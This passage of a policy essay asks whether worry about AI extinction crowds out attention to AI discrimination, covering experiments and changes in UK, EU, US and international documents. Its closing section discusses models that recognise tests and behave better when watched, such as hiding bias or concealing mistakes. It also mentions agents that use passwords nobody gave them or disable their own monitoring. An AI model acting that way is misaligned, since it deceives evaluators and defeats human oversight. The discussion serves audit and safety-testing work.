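The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). Study 3 did not reproduce the fall, though it was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Its published p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. The experiments are good evidence against a large distraction effect on readers, but they do not rule out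 a small one.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about politics. A participant could rate both kinds of risk highly without giving anything up, while a minister with time for one bill has to choose. Five headlines are also different from years of news coverage. The researchers decided what each group read, so the experiments cannot show whether editors who run more stories about extinction run fewer about biased welfare software. The experiments also did not measure what governments fund or what laws they pass.

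Some people who want AI regulated have concluded that talk of extinction doesn't help their cause. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Discrimination is not among those topics, so a campaign that moved from distant harms to these nearer ones could still do nothing for people rejected by a biased model.

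### Where official documents put discrimination

Official documents are closer to what the critics are worried about, and several have moved discrimination to the edge or left it out.

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four priorities for early tests, one of which was AI's effects on society, including "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination". On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said that the institute's work would not change. His claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 list, unless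 the institute had never done much about bias.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies for discrimination. Critics remained concerned. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory, on the grounds that the most advanced models have vulnerabilities that could themselves threaten national security.

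The government turned towards security, and bias fell outside that focus. The institute's new priorities include chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which already harm people. It would therefore be misleading to say that concern about extinction pushed out concern about discrimination.

The international report on AI safety, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit in Britain, changed in a similar way. The interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), lists biased outputs among the harms AI was already causing. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), includes bias among the risks from malfunctions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a narrower scope and, according to a footnote, no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright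 or environmental effects. The change was meant to focus the report on risks that arise from the most capable systems and to complement broader assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. Roytburg and Miller criticise such reports for largely neglecting bias. They cite the 2025 edition, which did cover it, but the criticism fits the 2026 edition well.

In the European Union, the argument was about a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reported that the third draft moved discrimination from the list of risks that developers had to assess to an optional list. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act itself mentions harmful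 bias and discrimination as risks. In a joint letter posted by CDT (2025), civil society groups added that the draft departed from an international consensus. They cited as evidence the international safety report, which also dropped bias less than a year later.

Under the final code, developers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the types to consider include risks to fundamental rights. Whether a developer tests for discrimination therefore depends largely on whether it considers discrimination a systemic risk of its own model.

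In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they expected the duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies and thought the Act was aimed at risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Discrimination does not fit that description well. A simple points score can discriminate, and in the hiring tests by Gao and colleagues, the only model that clearly favoured white names was the oldest. But a model can also be a systemic risk because of how many people use it. If thousands of employers screen applicants with the same model, a small bias in it could deny jobs to more people than a large bias at any one firm.

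American policy has changed for reasons unrelated to the risk of extinction. In 2023 NIST, the standards agency that tests face recognition, published a framework for managing AI risks that named fairness as one feature of trustworthy AI. In July 2025 the Trump administration directed NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction came from the same opposition to race-conscious policy that led the administration to abandon disparate impact.

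California addressed the two concerns in separate measures. Its law on frontier models, signed in September 2025, deals with catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and does not cover discrimination. The state's rules on automated hiring took effect within days of the signing.

| Document | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|
| UK institute, 2023 | Inside |
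| UK institute, since February 2025 | Absent; left to other government programmes |
| International report, 2024 and 2025 | Inside |
| International report, 2026 | Absent; left to other assessments |
| EU code, before the third draft | Inside, and compulsory |
| EU code, third draft | Optional |
| EU code, final version | Largely left to the developer's judgement |
| NIST framework, 2023 | Inside |
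| California's frontier law, 2025 | Absent; separate rules cover hiring |

This is the critics' best evidence, but it does not show that one concern displaced the other. Specialised bodies have good reasons to divide up the work, and people who test whether models help with biological weapons may be poor judges of a hiring model. But the division helps only if another body deals with discrimination. California already has rules on hiring software, while the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and American federal agencies are withdrawing from disparate impact cases. Where protection is delayed or withdrawn, assigning discrimination to another body does little for someone rejected by a biased model. To blame fear of extinction for these gaps, critics would have to show that the bodies responsible for discrimination would otherwise have had more money or stronger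 powers.

### Opposing the same bill

The two camps have sometimes taken the same side on legislation. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban threatened Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as well as any state rules for frontier models. It was opposed by both the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, and the AI Now Institute, from the critics' side. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

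The two organisations did not have to agree about extinction, because each wanted states to keep a power it hoped they would use. The vote shows that the two concerns need not compete for legislators' support. It doesn't show how much either organisation mattered, since many state officials of both parties also opposed the ban. The concerns are more likely to compete when legislators write a single federal law and have to decide which harms it covers.

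### Models that recognise a test

Both camps rely on tests but have begun to doubt them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh placed 163 papers outside the disengaged group, and about three-quarters of those from each field discussed what it takes for evidence to support a claim that a system is safe. One reason for doubt is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

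Suppose a hiring model favours white names by 2 percentage points in real use, but recognises 80% of test applications as tests and treats all names equally in those. An auditor will then measure a gap of only 0.4 points (20% of 2). Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of applications, so the auditor will need about 25 times as many to detect this gap as to detect the full one. Similarly, if a model conceals a mistake from its user in one real task in 100, but recognises 80% of safety tests and never does so in those, a tester will see this in only one test in 500.

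A model's recognizing a test does no damage if the model behaves the same way regardless, and testers can make recognition less likely. Safety testers could borrow the idea of Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised sets, in which no single request reveals the comparison. But safety testers have a harder task, because they often need to know what a model does when it finds an unguarded password or a chance to switch off its own monitoring, and such situations look suspicious however carefully they are written.

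Fairness auditors can avoid the problem by counting whom a system selects in real use. Safety researchers cannot wait for a catastrophe before collecting data, but they can monitor real use for milder forms of the behaviour that could cause one, such as an agent using a password nobody gave it, and compare how often it occurs there and in tests.
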